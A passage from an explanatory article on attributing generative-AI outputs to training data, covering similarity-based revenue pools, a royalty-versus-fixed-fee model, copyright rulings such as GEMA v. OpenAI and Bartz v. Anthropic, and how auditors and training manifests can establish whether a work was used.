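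STIM named Sureel its preferred attribution provider in September 2025. Warner Music Group bought Sureel in June 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. A company that collects royalties therefore now owns a tool that helps decide who receives them. That is a good reason to have an outsider test the tool's scores, though it doesn't show that they are biased.

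For text, ProRata splits an AI answer into separate factual claims and looks for each one in the sources the system used to write it. It then calculates each source's share of all the claims. This measures how much of the answer the sources support, and it can leave claims without a source. If an answer contains ten claims, of which one publisher supports five and another supports two, their shares are 50% and 20%, and the other 30% isn't assigned to anyone. Josh Freeman of ProRata told Newstex that the company shares half the revenue from its search service, Gist, in proportion to these claims. ProRata doesn't explain what happens to the money for unsupported claims, and it notes that payment is determined by contracts rather than scores.

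None of these four organisations gives a false match rate in its description of the method. Serrà and colleagues at Sony AI and Sony Group were less confident than the sellers, writing in 2026 that current attribution methods were too unreliable for real-world use.

### A pool that pays for resemblance

Suppose the operator of an image generator earns $1 from a picture of a sunset and divides the money among three photographers in proportion to their similarity scores. Suppose also that removing any one photographer's work doesn't change the picture.

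| Photographer | Similarity score | Payment by similarity | Payment by effect of removal | Payment by similarity after Ben adds five near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.75 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.20 |
| Ben | 0.45 | $0.30 | $0 | $0.72 |
| Chloe | 0.30 | $0.20 | $0 | $0.08 |

The similarity payments are shares, so they always add up to $1, even though none of the three made a difference. The last column shows how easy the rule is to exploit. Ben's six pictures together score 2.70 out of a total of 3.75, so he gets 72% without contributing anything new.

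*Reward Simulator*, an online demonstration, splits subscription revenue in a similar way. It searches 10 million images for those most similar to a picture the visitor selects or uploads. It lists as an assumption that the similarity scores indicate influence.

Paying nobody would also be hard to defend, because the generator needed sunset photographs from somebody, even if it could do without any one photographer. Dai acknowledged to the Art Newspaper columnist Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that there would be no model without all the artworks. If the company keeps the money whenever no work qualifies, it also has a conflict of interest, because it profits from a high threshold.

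Paying by similarity is most defensible as a convention. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that music markets already divide money using samples, proxies, reporting thresholds and negotiated rules. Photographers could likewise agree to share revenue by resemblance, without anyone claiming that the listed pictures caused the output. It would then not matter that Ana's work was dispensable. The parties would still have to decide how to count near-copies and who gets the money when nothing passes the threshold, and the company couldn't honestly advertise the payments as a measure of influence.

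### When a fixed fee is better

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, calculate how much of a musician's payment should depend on attribution. In their model, a creator receives a fixed fee plus a royalty, which is a rate $\rho$ multiplied by the revenue that the tool attributes to the creator's catalogue. Let $a$ be the catalogue's true contribution and $\hat a$ the tool's estimate of it. The informativeness of the estimate is

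$$I=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat a,a)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat a)},$$

which is the slope of the line that best predicts the true contribution from the estimate. It is 0 if the estimate is useless.

A royalty that follows true contributions is desirable, but a noisy one makes income unpredictable. The researchers therefore choose the $\rho$ that maximises

$$\rho\,C-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\rho^2V,$$

where $C$ is the covariance between attributed revenue and the revenue the catalogue truly contributed, $V$ is the variance of attributed revenue, and $\alpha$ measures how much the creator dislikes risk. Setting the derivative $C-\alpha\rho V$ to zero gives $\rho=C/(\alpha V)$. Under their assumptions $C/V=I$, so the best rate is $I/\alpha$, within the limits of 0 and 1.

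To measure informativeness, they trained the music generator Stable Audio Open further on the catalogues of 22 artists, then repeated the training 22 times, leaving out a different catalogue each time. They measured how each omission affected 200 generated pieces and compared these effects with the estimates of two attribution methods. At most one of the 22 catalogues had an estimate precise enough for royalties to do better than a fixed fee. For the typical catalogue, the signal was about one-twentieth as large as the noise, so $I$ is about 0.05. With $\alpha=2$, the royalty rate would be about 2.4%, and nearly all the payment would be a fixed fee.

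The two methods did about equally well at ranking, but the scale of their scores differed by a factor of roughly 1,000. Some creators had a positive score from one method and a negative score from the other. A payment scheme uses the size of the scores, so good results on a ranking benchmark give little assurance that the payments would be right. In a second experiment, with melodies and harmonies by 100 artists, no catalogue qualified for royalties.

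Some of the apparent error may be random variation between training runs. Also, paying a royalty is optimal in the model only if matching payments to contributions counts as a benefit. Zhang and colleagues prove that a platform interested only in its own profit would always choose a fixed fee, because it would have to pay creators extra to accept the risk of a royalty.

### Access and copying

Under US copyright law, someone who claims that an output infringes their work must show that the defendant copied the work and took enough of its protected expression. If nobody admits to copying, a court can infer it from similarity and access, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see the work. Two people who independently photograph the same bridge have not infringed each other's copyright, however similar their pictures are.

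A match can be evidence of access or of copying. If it shows that the work was in the training set, the developer had access to it. Resemblance helps to show copying, but it may be a coincidence or may concern something that copyright doesn't protect, such as a common chord progression. Influence is also relevant to copying because it helps explain why the two works are alike. A false match is the most damaging error for somebody making an accusation, while a missed source is the most damaging for a company that screens its outputs before selling them.

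A payment system can act on a match without finding that anyone infringed copyright. The musicology site Musicologize gives the example of Content ID, YouTube's system for recognising recordings, which pays or blocks people based on matches and sometimes flags public-domain recordings.

### What courts have accepted

The clearest ruling on reproduction came from the Munich Regional Court, which on 11 November 2025 largely upheld GEMA's claim against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. GEMA collects royalties for songwriters. *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025) reports that both sides agreed OpenAI had used the lyrics for training, so the case depended on whether the models had memorised and reproduced them. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that simple questions to ChatGPT brought back large parts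 of the lyrics word for word.

The court decided that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court counted both the memorised lyrics in the model and the lyrics shown to users as reproductions. OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Because the training was undisputed and the output could be compared directly with the lyrics, GEMA could make its case without a similarity or influence score.

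Two US rulings in June 2025 concerned fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but said that the flood of competing works from AI would often decide such cases. The plaintiffs had not presented the evidence needed to support that argument. Paul Melcher argued in Kaptur that winning on it requires licensing data and economists rather than side-by-side pictures.

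Neither ruling settled the matter. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, was still urging another federal judge not to rely on *Kadrey* and *Bartz* in the litigation against OpenAI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the same month a US appeals court ruled against a legal research startup in a dispute over Westlaw's content, but noted that the case did not involve generative AI.

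Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending US lawsuits over generative AI. They expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, but had no clients as of July 2026. The Munich ruling fits this prediction because GEMA relied on simple queries.

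If courts take this approach, the number of attempts becomes important evidence. A model that reproduces a page once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once if somebody tries 1,000 times. An expert who shows the court only the successful attempt leaves out how hard the page was to extract. The expert should report the total number of attempts and every prompt, including any part of the page that the prompt contained.

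### Whether an unattributable output rebuts access

Dai and Gifford suggest their result could help defendants. They write that if a model would have made the same picture without the plaintiff's work, this "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". Dai told Yavuz that a company could remove a disputed image and show a court that the output stays the same.

This argument seems to address the wrong element. A developer who put a painting in the training set had access to it, whether or not it affected the output. An output that stays the same when the painting is removed is better evidence about copying, because it suggests that the resemblance has another cause. But that cause may be other versions of the painting, such as the parodies of David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* that Yavuz mentions. Copying from a copy is ordinarily still copying, so removing only the original file doesn't answer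 the accusation.

Gifford told MIT that companies claiming their outputs are not infringing derivatives need to change their models so that they can show this. Screening outputs by their counterfactual radius would not be enough, because near-copies could slip through. Commenting on the study, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that attribution would be valuable if it could distinguish copying from coincidence. But he said it will probably fail for the models people care about, so courts "will need to resort to other methods for assessing copying".

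Melcher objects that scale becomes a legal shield. A company that takes a thousand paintings might produce traceable outputs, while one that takes a billion might not. Dai also sees the irony that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." This is a strong objection to treating unattributability as proof of good conduct. But the protection would cover at most the outputs. Yavuz notes that a company could still be liable for how it trained the model, and the *Bartz* ruling shows that a court can also judge separately how a company obtained its data.

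An artist can use the developer's records to prove that a work was in the training set, and a model's close reproduction of the work is itself evidence. Some press coverage went well beyond the study's findings, including Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI*, whose headline called such proof impossible.

### What "no source found" tells an auditor

An auditor usually wants to know whether a model's training data includes particular works that the developer had no permission to use. The most serious error is missing a source, because the auditor then certifies a model that should have failed.

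Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model trained on a certain photograph. The search tool finds 90% of the sources in its index and gives false matches for 1% of inputs that have no source there. If the index holds the whole training set, "no source found" lowers the chance from 10% to about 1%. If it holds a random 60% of the training set, the chance falls only to about 5%. If the developer has left out the files that might cause trouble, the chance stays at 10%, because the tool was equally likely to find nothing whether or not the model trained on the photograph. The auditor therefore needs to know both how large the index is and who chose its contents.

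Bria's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which EU law requires, shows how hard it is to list all of a model's training data. Bria trained its FIBO image models on 479 million licensed images, but the models also contain two components from other companies. One compresses and reconstructs images. The other interprets prompts and was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens of text. Bria makes no claim about the origin of the training data for either component. Even a perfect search of the 479 million images could establish only that the source is not among them. That limit is hard to reconcile with the statement in *Licensed training catalog* that "We know exactly where every output comes from."

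### Records made before training

Bria's summary can still be used to resolve some questions that no search can. The company stopped collecting training images in June 2025, so a photograph taken in March 2026 cannot have been among them, however similar a match looks. The summary is less useful to a photographer with an older picture, because it gives totals rather than a list of files.

A manifest, or full list of training files, would answer that question. The developer records each file's source, licence and hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. The developer signs and dates the list before training starts, so that nobody can change it later without being noticed. An auditor can compute the hash of a disputed file and look it up. Cropping a picture changes its hash, so the developer also has to keep the files, or at least their embeddings, to make near-copies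 searchable. The manifest should cover the data used in training, after any filtering.

Later matching can't replace this record, because a new index won't contain files the developer has deleted, and if the index has grown since training, a match may be newer than the model. Records also make better tests possible. A developer who randomly sets aside some files before training, as Banaei and colleagues did, gives auditors inputs they know have no source.

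Models memorise some works, and people can extract them, so Melcher goes too far in arguing that a trained model contains no link between images and outputs for a forensic tool to recover. A manifest also has limits. It can show that a work was in the training data but not that the work influenced an output, and Creative Commons' *Attribution and AI Outputs* (2026) points out that a developer who collects web pages may know only the address of a page that contains one person's article, other people's comments and a third party's pictures.

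### From a match to a decision

| Type of match | What it supports | Further check before acting |
|---|---|---|
| High similarity score | Resemblance, on that measure | Compare the score with the best scores of similar inputs that have no source |
| Exact match in the training data | Presence of the matching part, and so access | Check whether it is a stock phrase, boilerplate or public-domain material |
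| High influence score | An estimated effect on the model's predictions | Compare it with the variation between training runs, then remove the item and its near-copies |
| Output changes after removal of the work and its near-copies, but not after removal of a random group | Influence | In a copyright dispute, compare the protected expression |
| Long passage that the model reproduces | Memorisation of that passage or a near-copy | Count the attempts and check how much of the passage the prompt contained |
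| Document that backs up a statement | Support | For a claim of influence, find out whether the model used the document |
| Percentage share of a payment | The result of a payment rule | Ask for the raw scores and for what happens when no work qualifies |
| "No source found" | No match above the threshold in this index | Check the missed source rate, what the index leaves out and the training records |
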